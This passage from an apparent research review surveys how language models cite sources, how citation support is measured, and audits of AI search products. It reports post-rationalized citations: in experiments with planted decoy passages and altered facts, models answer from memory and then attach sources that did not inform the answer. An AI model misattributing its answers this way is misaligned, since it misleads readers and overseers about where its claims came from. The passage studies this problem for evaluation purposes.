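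CaRR depends on a judge model, whose decisions about support matched a human reviewer's in 95% of 164 cases. It also needs training questions with known answers and clues that a program can separate, which many real requests lack. The gain may come from rewarding agents for working through every clue rather than from requiring citations, because the researchers did not test a version that did the first without the second.

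### The same model with and without citations

To learn whether requiring citations makes answers more accurate, researchers have to compare the same model with and without the requirement. *LongCite* (2024) defines a "correctness ratio" for this purpose, the score for answers with citations divided by the score for answers without them, so a ratio of 100% means that citing makes no difference to the score.

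One of the closest comparisons is between two versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same questions and answers about long documents, with citations included in the answers for only one version. *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an average correctness of 69.6 out of 100 with citations and 67.6 without. The grader, another language model, did not see the citations. Most of the difference comes from one of the five tasks, summarizing government reports. On the other four, the averages are 71.9 with citations and 70.9 without. The two versions' scores also come from separate research teams, so a gap this small may not reflect a real difference.

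Chuang and colleagues then trained the citing model further to improve its citations. Their combined measure of citation precision and recall rose from 73.8 to 77.9, while correctness barely changed, from 69.6 to 69.8. Two other projects found the same pattern. *VeriCite* (2025) describes a system that filters out unsupported statements with an entailment checker. Removing the checker made the citations much worse but hardly affected correctness. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) varied how much text each citation covered. The best setting for Llama 70B improved its citation score by 25.5% and its accuracy by only 0.8%. For Llama 8B, citations improved by 27.8% and accuracy fell by 2.3%.

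Experiments that change only the instructions or the output format give less consistent results. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* compared answers from small models with and without a requirement to quote after every claim. On factual biomedical questions, the score rose from 37 to as much as 53 when the models had to quote. This score measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer, so a model that stays close to its documents may score higher without being more accurate.

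The yes-or-no questions in the same study avoid this problem, because the score depends on whether the model chose correctly. For biomedical questions, the score was 39 without citations, 82 when the prompt asked for them, and 64 when software enforced the format. For questions written by experts in many fields, the scores were 49, 61 and 39. The models did best when asked but not forced to cite, but they often skipped the citations on these questions when not forced, so it's hard to credit the citations for the gain.

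Asking for citations can also make a model less accurate. *OmniTrace* (2026) reports that accuracy on questions about videos fell from 72.3% when the prompt told Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that handles text, sound and video, to cite a source after each sentence. The model cited a valid source in only 31% of its video responses.

Comparisons between products are weaker evidence, because the products differ in many other ways. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found only a weak link between how often six models cited sources and how often they were right, and with so few models the link could easily be chance. GPT-5 cited sources in 98% of its responses and was correct 85% of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources in 85% and was correct 94% of the time.

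These comparisons give little reason to expect that teaching a model to cite will make its answers much more accurate. The largest gains appear either on measures that favour copied wording or in cases where models often leave out the citations.

### Learning when to decline

A model can also make the answers it gives more accurate by declining to answer when it lacks support. Simply telling it to do so has limited effect. *LegalCiteBench* (2026) tested three open models on requests for legal citations, with and without an instruction not to guess. Some invented fewer citations with the instruction, but all three still produced almost no correct ones.

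GopherCite's developers could adjust how often it declined to answer by moving the threshold, without retraining it. That rate is harder to control when a model learns during training when to decline. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong answer, and a reward for declining that varied from −1 to 0. When declining earned −1, the same as a wrong answer, models answered nearly every question. When it earned −0.9, they declined far more often, and raising the reward further changed little.

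A model that judged its chances well should decline more questions gradually as the reward for declining rises. If it has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. With a reward of −0.9 for declining, it would decline only when p was below 5%. With a reward of 0, it would decline whenever p was below 50%. The trained models responded much more abruptly, so developers could not choose a level of caution by setting the reward.

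*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) proposes setting the reward for declining separately for each question. The researchers estimate the probability p that an earlier version of the search agent answers the question correctly, then set the basic reward for declining at 1 − p. Answering earns p on average, so the agent should answer when p is above one half. A further adjustment discourages the agent from drifting towards declining every question or none.

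These rewards depend on whether an answer is correct, so developers can calculate them only for training questions with known answers. GopherCite's threshold works on any question, but it relies on predicting which answers raters will prefer and accept as supported. Raters accepted the claim that Red Bull gives you wings, so an answer making that claim might well have passed the threshold.

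## Checking whether the cited text supports the claim

Developers training a model to cite, and anyone auditing a system already in use, need a way to check whether the cited text supports the model's claims. They usually split the answer into claims, pair each claim with the text it cites, and have a person or an entailment checker judge each pair.

Splitting the answer takes care. "It reopened in May 2019 after fourteen months of repairs" contains two facts, and a passage may support only one of them. Each fact also has to make sense by itself, so "it" becomes "the Aldmoor footbridge". Language models now do much of this work. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) reports a check by people of how well a model had split 100 answers. Fewer than 2% of the model's 1,379 claims were faulty, but it had left out about one fact in six, and nobody tested the omitted facts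 for support.

### The standard for human judges

*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) proposed a standard for human judges called "attributable to identified sources". A claim meets the standard if a typical reader would agree with the sentence "According to the source, [claim]". In the paper's example, a source gives George Harrison's date of birth as 25 February 1943 and the release date of his first solo album as November 1968. The claim that Harrison was 25 when the album came out meets the standard, although the source doesn't state his age.

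Other cases are less clear. A source might give the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. Whether the source supports the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes depends on how much arithmetic and background knowledge the judge will supply.

The judges first read the answer without the source and decide whether they can understand it. Then they see the source and decide whether it supports everything in the answer. If one detail is unsupported, the whole answer fails. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because judges who can see it may use it to fill gaps in an unclear answer. The judges do not rate the quality of the source, which Rashkin and colleagues leave to a separate measure.

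### Citation recall and citation precision

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the ALCE benchmark, which automates a similar test with an entailment checker.

Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. A sentence scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and its cited passages, joined together, imply it. Otherwise it scores 0.

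Citation precision is the share of citations that are useful. A citation scores 0 if its sentence lacks full support. It also scores 0 if it is irrelevant, meaning the cited passage alone does not imply the sentence and the sentence's other citations are enough. Every other citation scores 1. Unlike the precision and recall that Saxena and colleagues used, these scores don't require a list of the right citations.

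Suppose a model writes five sentences about the footbridge and includes six citations. Passage 1 lists the town's car parks, and passage 2 reports that the bridge reopened after fourteen months of repairs. Passage 3 names Ada Lorne as the designer, passage 4 gives Lorne's birthplace, and passage 5 gives the cost of the repairs but not the budget.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Sentence's recall score | Citations' precision scores |
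|---|---|---|---|
| The footbridge reopened in May 2019. | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The repairs took fourteen months. | 2 and 1 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| The designer, Ada Lorne, was born in Leeds. | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| The repairs cost £2.1 million, more than the council had planned. | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Many cyclists use the bridge. | None | 0 | – |

Citation recall is 3/5, or 60%, and citation precision is 4/6, or 67%. Neither passage about Lorne implies the third sentence on its own, but both citations count towards precision because the sentence needs both. Deleting the uncited sentence about cyclists would raise only recall, to 75%, while dropping the citation to the car parks would raise only precision, to 80%.

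High citation scores don't guarantee a good answer. A system can get nearly perfect scores on both measures by copying out the top search result and citing it, so ALCE also scores whether the answer is fluent and correct.

The same answer can score differently under other rules. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules used at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which runs shared tests for search systems. A passage earned half a point for supporting part of a sentence, and the judges examined only the first citation in each sentence to save money. Under those rules, the first two sentences about the footbridge would earn 1 point each and the next two half a point each. The total would be 3 points from four citations, for a precision of 75% instead of 67%.

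### Where checkers and people disagree

Gao and colleagues found that the verdicts of ALCE's checker matched those of human judges 85% of the time for recall and 78% for precision. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.70 for recall and 0.53 for precision, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

Partial support explains part of the difference. Suppose a sentence gives both the reopening date and the length of the repairs, and cites one passage with both facts and another with only the date. ALCE's rule marks the second passage as irrelevant, but the human judges would have accepted it. Newer language models can also serve as checkers. In *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, one such model agreed with people on 81% of 200 statements when partial support counted as no support.

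Thakur and colleagues made a much larger comparison, with about 11,000 pairs of sentences and passages from 45 systems. People and GPT-4o judged whether each pair showed full, partial or no support. People working from scratch chose the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time. On a different set of topics, people saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%, perhaps partly because they were reluctant to overrule it. The people working from scratch were also stricter, finding no support in 35% of pairs, compared with 18% for GPT-4o.

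When GPT-4o and a human judge disagreed, the human was not necessarily right. Another person judged 537 of the disputed pairs afresh and agreed with GPT-4o about half the time and with the original judge about a third of the time. GPT-4o sometimes gave partial credit to a passage that merely shared the sentence's theme. Human judges overlooked statements in the middle of passages and sometimes seemed to rely on what they already knew about the topic. Despite these disagreements, people and GPT-4o ranked the 45 systems in a similar order, so automatic checkers are more trustworthy for comparing systems than for deciding whether a particular citation supports its sentence.

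Automatic checkers' scores become less reliable when a system uses them to choose its answers. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question, then kept the one that a checker scored highest for citation recall. On one set of questions, this raised citation recall by 8.6 percentage points according to the checker but only 4.6 according to people.

Legal citations are a harder test because they often point to an exact page. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, altered real citations in court opinions and legal briefs, then asked 14 language model configurations whether the newly cited text supported the claim. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When Verma changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. They tended to accept a wrong page because it discussed the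 right topic.

Models that caught more of these errors often rejected more valid citations. In court opinions, GPT-4o caught 61% of the wrong pages but rejected 35% of the valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 37% and rejected 4%. Some of the altered pages may still have supported the claim, since legal analysts agreed with Verma's labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

Even a perfect checker would judge only support, so it would still miss post-rationalization.

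### Audits of systems in use

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes an early audit by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in March 2025. The researchers gave eight AI search tools excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 news publishers and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. A Google search for any of the excerpts returned the original article among the first three results. The AI tools frequently gave wrong or speculative answers when they should have declined, and some invented links or cited copies of the article on other sites. The audit tested whether the tools could identify a source, which is easier to score than whether a source supports a claim, because each question has one right answer.

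Xu and colleagues checked whether cited pages supported the claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results and reach more than two billion people. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches and collected the 7,583 overviews that appeared. A language model split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of every page its overview cited. Of the 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. No cited page mentioned most of these unsupported claims, and a cited page contradicted about a quarter of them. Few readers open the cited pages, so most would not discover the contradictions.

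Some of these failures may come from the method. The researchers did not collect text from social media pages, and counting every claim those pages might have supported as supported would lower the unsupported share to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts had often changed by the time the software read the cited pages. The method may also have missed some failures, because it counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview backed it, even if that page was attached to a different claim.

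In a later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations with grading criteria written by doctors. A checking model called HallOumi compared each statement with the pages cited for it and found support for 47% of the 12,175 statements it could check. HallOumi was stricter than people, and correcting for this raised the estimate to 57%, with a margin of error of about 12 points. A further 21% of all statements were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. Google's overview included advice to keep the child awake, which was not on any of the cited pages.

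The health questions in one audit were longer and more complex than the trending searches in the other, and the researchers used different checkers, ways of dividing the text and rules about which pages counted. The two audits therefore don't show that AI Overviews became less reliable between spring and autumn.

In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested ten models from five companies on 11,200 questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites on subjects such as medicine, law and programming. Software was able to retrieve about 58% of the pages the models cited. A language model then scored 761,495 pairs of citing sentences and cited pages from 1 to 5 for how faithfully the sentence reflected the page. It gave 30.6% of the pairs a 1 or 2, which the researchers count as a failure. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% to 44.9% across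 the ten models. In most pairs, the page either fully supported the sentence or gave no basis for it at all. Each citation was scored separately, so a sentence that needs two sources could fail against each of them.

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* found only a weak link between citing sources and being right. Over 14 days in February 2026, researchers asked six commercial chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about BBC stories published the same day in six languages. Spearman's correlation between the chatbots' rankings for citation rate and accuracy was 0.31, where 1 means the rankings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The p-value was 0.54, which means that unrelated rankings would show a correlation at least this strong more than half the time.

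### Why support is not truth

An answer can follow its source and still be wrong. In the news study, about a third of the errors occurred because the chatbot had found a source on the right topic that gave different details. According to one article from the BBC's Hindi service, Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but a chatbot answered from English-language reports that put the figure at 10% to 12%. A checker comparing the answer with those reports would have found that they fully supported it.

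A source can also be deliberately false. TechSpot reports that a BBC journalist published a blog post containing false information and later found Google repeating it. A citation to that post would fully support the false claims.

An answer can also be correct even though its sources don't support it. For the *New York Times*, the AI company Oumi, which developed HallOumi, analysed 4,326 Google searches that used factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of overviews were correct when Google used its Gemini 2 model and 91% after it switched to Gemini 3. The Decoder also reports that the share of correct answers that readers could not verify from the linked pages rose from 37% to 56%. TechSpot gives 37% and 56% as shares of all searches, so it's unclear exactly what they measure. Google said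 the study had "serious holes".

Agnoli and colleagues measured support and accuracy in the same overviews. They had GPT-4.1 grade the overviews against the doctors' criteria, and found that those with better-supported statements were no more accurate (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40% for accuracy and completeness combined, and those with citations scored 39%. The model may have written the overviews from what it learned in training and added citations afterwards, or the cited pages may have been out of date. The study could not distinguish between these explanations.

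### Scoring the sources

A support check doesn't test whether the source is reliable, so auditors score source quality separately. One method is to rate whole websites. Xu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 1 that combines expert and public ratings of 11,520 sites. Reuters scores 1.00, the *New York Times* 0.86 and Facebook 0.41. Sites cited in AI Overviews averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of search results. But the top search result alone averaged 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the overviews on the same searches. Only 60% of the overviews' citations led to a site with a rating.

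Website ratings cannot distinguish a careful page from a careless one on the same site. Agnoli and colleagues therefore scored individual health pages on six criteria, such as whether the page gives its authors' credentials, references, dates and funding. Pages cited in the overviews did slightly worse than the top five search results on four of the six. But scores on these criteria barely predicted whether the overview was right. Four of the criteria came from a checklist published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, and overviews whose sources did better on that checklist were very slightly less accurate and complete (a correlation of −0.05). For the other two criteria, the correlation was 0.10.

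The right kind of source also depends on the question. A personal blog may be a reasonable source for a recipe but not for a drug dose. Seo and colleagues rated how suitable six kinds of source were for each of ten subject areas, and asked panels of specialists to check the ratings. By these ratings, 27.1% of citations came from unsuitable sources. For GPT-5, only 8% of citations came from unsuitable sources, but 42% failed the test of faithfulness to the source. The corresponding figures for Claude Haiku were 30% and 12%, a difference that a single score for citation quality would hide.

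All these methods rate the website, the page or the kind of source, not the particular statement the model cites. The council record with the mistyped year would do well on most of them, since it is an official document on a suitable subject. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the record with independent evidence of when the footbridge reopened.

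## Testing whether the model used the text it cites

A support check doesn't show whether a claim came from the cited text or from the model's training, so researchers change the text and run the model again. They have inserted the model's own words into a passage that doesn't support the claim, replaced a fact in the passages that do, and removed passages.

### Planting the model's own words

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them. It is the published version of the paper that defined faithful citation.

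In one test, the researchers gave the model five retrieved passages and asked who played Apollo Creed in the film *Rocky*. The model named Carl Weathers and cited two of the passages. The researchers then copied his name to the end of an unrelated document about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and added that document to the passages. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer and cited the same two passages plus the one about Nixon.

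The Nixon document contains nothing about *Rocky*, so the model could not have learned from it who played the part. Wallat and colleagues treat citations like this as evidence of post-rationalization, in which the model answers first and then picks a document to cite by matching words.

When the researchers altered a randomly chosen document, the model cited it in 12% of cases (116 of 936). When they altered a document that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, the figure was 57% (273 of 476). When they altered one that the model had cited for a different statement, it was 55% (290 of 525).

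The planted words might have turned some of these documents into real evidence. To check, the researchers gave the model only the altered document. The model repeated its original statement in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% or more when it had only documents it had originally cited. The researchers had expected a rate near zero, but most of the altered documents still did not give the model enough to produce the statement.

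Wallat and colleagues summarize the result as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, but the 57% is the share of planted decoys that the model cited. Unlike ordinary documents, the decoys had the model's own words added to them. The test therefore shows that matching words can attract a citation, but not how often they do so in normal use.

### Adding a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and required exactly one citation per sentence. When they asked who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, the model named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, an article about him. They then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to passage 4, a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still there.

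A model might cite an altered passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compared each result with a control run that lacked those words:

Attributable rate = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

The first term is the share of claims for which the model cites the altered passage, and the second is the share for which it cites the same passage without the planted words. On Natural Questions, a set of real search questions, the model cited the altered passage for 52 of 371 claims and the version without the planted words for none of them. The attributable rate was 52/371 − 0/371 = 14.0%.

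The zero follows from the experiment's design. The researchers planted words only in passages that the model had not cited for that claim. Removing those words restored the original input, and because the model always chose its most probable next word, it wrote the same answer as before.

The control made a large difference when the researchers planted words in passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer in 79% to 90% of cases. But it had cited all of these passages before the change, so the control rate was 100% and the attributable rate was negative. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the matching sentence, the attributable rate was 11% to 20%.

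Khan and Bhuyan also tested whether training a model to answer correctly makes its citations more faithful. They compared Qwen2.5 7B with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it by rewarding correct final answers. The table shows attributable rates for words planted in uncited passages.

| Questions | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
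| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents did reliably better than the base model. R-Search did slightly worse on all four sets, but the difference was statistically significant only on RAGTruth. The study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven percentage points, so it could have missed a small improvement. R-Search was also rewarded for steps in its searches, but none of the agents was rewarded for citing the right passage.

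The agents had learned to run their own searches, but in this test they had to answer from five fixed passages. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions, compared with 30% for the base model. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit when the agents search for themselves.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that some of these citations may not be post-rationalized. The prompt told the model to answer from the passages, and the words in its answer were in passage 4 after the change. A summary about the Joker that ends with "Heath Ledger plays the" hints at the answer, although it doesn't name the film. Nobody has checked by hand how many cases are like this.

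### Why the two studies' rates differ

Command R+'s 57% and Qwen2.5 7B's 14% come from different measurements. Command R+ could cite several documents for one statement, so the Nixon document counted as cited even though the model kept its original citations. Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence, so the altered passage had to replace the original to count.

The studies also counted different cases. Wallat and colleagues discarded cases where the original words did not reappear in the new answer. If they had kept these cases and counted them as not citing the altered document, the 57% would have been 39% (273 of 702). Khan and Bhuyan kept every case because the four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when nobody had planted them, so repeating the words doesn't show that planting had any effect.

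The studies also differed in their models, planted words and choice of documents. Wallat and colleagues got their highest rate from documents that the model had classified as relevant, while Khan and Bhuyan used any retrieved passage that the model had not cited for the claim.

Khan and Bhuyan describe their result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, but this figure, too, measures how often a model follows a decoy. Most of the decoys also fail to support the claim, so a careful reader who opened the cartoon summary could reject the citation. Neither study measures how often a model cites a passage that supports its answer but did not influence it, as in the Berlin example.

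### Changing a fact in the passages

Abbas and colleagues came closer to measuring this in November 2026, using a method called counterfactual value substitution. They find a number that appears in both the answer and the passages, replace it with a false one throughout the passages, and ask the question again.

Suppose the passages now give 1990 instead of 2019 as the year the footbridge reopened. If the model answers 1990, it took the year from the passages. If it still answers 2019, it used its parametric memory, because 2019 no longer appears in any passage. The researchers excluded numbers that appeared in the question, and discarded the 19% to 24% of cases in which the model gave neither the old answer nor the new one.

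The study tested six open models on 800 questions each. The table shows how often the models answered from memory and how often they attached a citation to each kind of answer.

| Model | Answers from memory | Memory answers with a citation | Passage answers with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
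| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The four larger models cited almost as often when they answered from memory as when they used the passages, so readers could tell almost nothing about where an answer came from by whether it had a citation. The smallest model gave only six answers from memory, and its 17% is one of those six.

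These rates depend on how much the researchers changed the numbers. They normally moved dates by 18 to 40 years. Moving them by only two to five years lowered the rate from 8.2% to 4.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 13.3% to 8.5% for the 14B model, while moving them by 120 to 200 years raised it to 16.3% and 17.6%. It is reasonable for a model to reject an absurd date, so the smaller changes give a better estimate of how often a model ignores its passages. Adding four worked examples to the prompt also raised the rate for Qwen2.5 7B, from 5.4% to 12.6%.

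The test can also miss answers from memory. Qwen2.5 7B could give the right number without any passages for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of these it switched to the false number when the passages changed. This shows that the passages can override the model's memory, but not that the model needed or used them when they agreed with its memory.

### The overlooked titles

An early version of this test gave rates about twice as high, because the researchers had changed the text of the passages but not their titles. A passage titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might give the year as 2029 in its text. A model that answered 2016 could have read the year in the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

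The researchers discovered the problem when people labeled a sample without seeing the automatic labels. The two sets of labels disagreed on 18 of 97 cases, and this problem caused 15 of those disagreements. After the researchers also changed the titles and excluded numbers that appeared in the question, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone running a test like this has to find every place where the original fact appears, including titles.

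### When the model objected

In about a quarter of its cases (140), Qwen2.5 14B reported the false number but also gave the number from its memory and wrote that the source seemed wrong. The 7B model did this once, Llama 3.1 8B did it five times, and the smaller models never did. In one case, the altered passages dated the last season of the television show *Jersey Shore* to 2029. The 14B model repeated the date but added that the dates "seem unusually high" and might be an error.

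Abbas and colleagues count an answer as coming from the passage if it gives the passage's number, even if it also objects to the passage. Leaving these objecting answers out would raise the 14B model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. Three people who judged 120 of this model's answers often disagreed with the decision to count them. Their majority verdict differed from the automatic label in 20 cases, and 15 of those were objecting answers.

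Neither label describes these answers well. They include what the source contained and why it might be wrong, which is more informative than either number alone. A test that records only which number the model chose misses this information.

### Removing passages

Another approach, which researchers call deletion-based attribution, is to remove part of the text and measure how much less likely the model becomes to write the same answer. It doesn't require a false replacement, so it also works for claims without numbers.

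In *ProvenAI*, Faizan and Alharthi (2026) describe a simple test that removes one document at a time and generates a new answer. In one example, a cited document had little influence, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the output. But they set the threshold for influence so that about half of the documents normally pass, which makes the seven less striking. With ten documents, the test needs eleven runs per question, and they switched it off for their full evaluation of 7,405 questions, so they have no overall rate to report.

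Removing one passage at a time can also miss evidence that appears twice. If two passages give the footbridge's reopening date, the model can still find the date when either one is removed, so both seem unimportant.

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many sentences at once. It makes at least 32 random selections of sentences, each of which keeps about half of the text, and calculates the probability p that the model would write the same statement from each selection. It then fits an equation to the results:

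log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if the selection includes sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. The weight wᵢ estimates how much that sentence raises or lowers the log-odds of the statement, and b is a constant. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In an example about the weather in Antarctica, the method needed 32 selections to find that two of 98 sentences were mainly responsible for the answer.

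SelfCite, from Chuang and colleagues, uses deletion to choose and train citations. It scores a citation by how much removing the cited text lowers the probability of the statement (necessity) and how well the cited text preserves that probability on its own (sufficiency). If C is all the supplied text, E the cited part and r the statement, then

Necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

Sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

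Suppose the model writes the sentence about the footbridge with probability 0.8 when it has all the passages, 0.1 without passage 2, and 0.6 with only passage 2. Using natural logarithms, the necessity of passage 2 is log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08, and its sufficiency is log(0.6/0.8) = −0.29. Their sum is 1.79. If the model already knew the date, the probability without passage 2 might be 0.75 instead of 0.1, and necessity would fall to 0.06 even though the passage still supports the claim.

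SelfCite generates ten possible citations for each statement and keeps the one with the highest total. When the model already trained on such choices also used this method, its combined citation precision and recall rose further, from 77.9 to 79.1. GPT-4o calculated these scores by judging whether the cited text supported the statement, so the gain shows that rewarding influence can improve support, but not whether the citations became more faithful.

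### Detecting answers from memory

Abbas and colleagues used the labels from their substitution test to check whether other methods could detect when a model had answered from memory. They measured each method by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen answer from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen answer from the passage. An AUROC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

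| Method | What it measures | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment checking | Whether any passage supports the claim | 0.51 |
| SelfCite's necessity score | The effect of removing the cited text | 0.59 |
| Removing one passage at a time | The largest effect of any single passage | 0.61 |
| SelfCite's sufficiency score | How well the cited text preserves the claim's probability | 0.67 |
| Removing all passages, whole sentence | The effect on the probability of the sentence | 0.67 |
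| Removing all passages, disputed number only | The effect on the model's certainty about that number | 0.79 |

The entailment checker did no better than guessing, and three other checkers did little better. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to post-rationalized citations inherently agreeing with the claims they are attached to. That explanation works well for ordinary use, when the passages and the model's memory contain the same fact.

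That doesn't fully explain the result of this experiment, because the researchers had removed the original number from the passages, so the passages contradicted every answer from memory. None of the passages Qwen2.5 7B cited for answers from memory contained the number in the answer, compared with 96.5% of those it cited for answers from the passages. A checker that compared numbers accurately should have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The checkers must also have missed contradictory numbers, so better checkers might do well on this test and still fail in ordinary use.

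Deletion-based methods did a little better on average, though ContextCite scored only 0.51, and the researchers ran it only on Qwen2.5 7B. All of these methods work less well when the evidence is duplicated or when it contains facts the model learned in training.

The best results came from scoring only the disputed number, an approach called token-level contrast. Suppose the model has written "The footbridge reopened in May" and is about to give the year. Without the passages, it might spread its probability over many years, and with them, put most of it on 2019. The year then probably came from the passages. If the model already gave 2019 a high probability without them, the year may have come from memory. Scoring the whole sentence hides some of this difference, because most of the other words don't show where the year came from.

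The comparison has to include a run without the passages. When the passages are present, a fact the model remembers looks like one it has just read, so confidence measures taken only under that condition were no better than chance for five of the six models and unreliable for the smallest.

### Why the best detector still falls short

The score of 0.79 applies only when someone has already identified the number to check. When the detector had to find the most suspicious number in each answer from Qwen2.5 7B itself, its score fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

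Token-level contrast also measures what the model has memorized, which isn't the same as what it used. According to the substitution test, only 13.2% of the claims whose number Qwen2.5 7B had already memorized came from memory, compared with 2.9% of the claims whose number it had not. The detector scored only 0.65 on the first group, where distinguishing memorization from use matters most.

A detector also has to find a fairly rare problem without raising too many false alarms. Precision here is the share of flagged claims that really came from memory. If missing such a claim is c times as bad as flagging a sound one, flagging helps only when

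precision > 1 / (1 + c)

If acting on a wrong flag is as bad as ignoring a correct one, the detector's flags are worth acting on only when its precision, the share of flags that are correct, exceeds 50%. Its best precision was 45%, for Qwen2.5 14B. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the detector isn't accurate enough to act on.

A false flag may only make a reader check a sound citation, while a missed case misleads them about where the answer came from. If a missed case is three times as bad as a false flag, flagging does more good than harm when more than 25% of flags are correct. With that weighting, flagging reduced the total harm from errors by 32% for the 14B model, but did not reduce it for three of the other five models. A developer would have to run the substitution test on their own model first to learn whether the detector was worth using.

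### How one model decides to cite

*How Do LLMs Cite?*, the June 2026 study that traced citation decisions inside Llama 3.1 8B, may explain why matching words attract citations. The researchers asked the model questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" and gave it either the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" or an unrelated sentence of the same form. After writing "Kampala", the model could open a bracket to begin a citation or end the sentence with a full stop.

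The researchers copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other and measured how this changed how much more likely it was to write the bracket than the full stop. The result depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the document and the question. Early in its processing, the model marked "Uganda" in the document and carried this information to "Uganda" in the question. Although the question was identical in both runs, replacing the activity at that word in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation.

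The model's activity at the answer, "Kampala", was not among the strongest influences on the citation. The researchers had expected this activity to be central if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from there. They could also change the citations without changing most of the answers. A 20% increase in the strength of the components that favoured citing restored more than 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on whether the answers were correct. A 40% reduction in the strength of the components that citing depended on removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, with a small loss of accuracy.

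These results suggest, but don't prove, that the model decides whether to cite partly in parallel with working out its answer. In these examples, the sentence that named the right country also gave its capital, so matching names led to the right decision. The experiment doesn't show whether the model would cite a sentence that mentioned Uganda without naming its capital. Other models may cite differently.

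### Does it matter if the citation supports the claim?

Corroboration, as Worledge and colleagues call it, is enough for a reader checking a single fact, even if the model answered from memory, but not for a reader who doesn't check every citation. Wallat and colleagues argue that readers should be able to judge an answer by the credibility of its sources, but this works only if the answer came from those sources. If the model produced the footbridge's reopening date from memory, the council's reputation for accurate records is no assurance that an unchecked answer is right. The detection results also show that it would be hard to enforce Wallat and colleagues' rule that a model answering from memory should cite itself or nothing.

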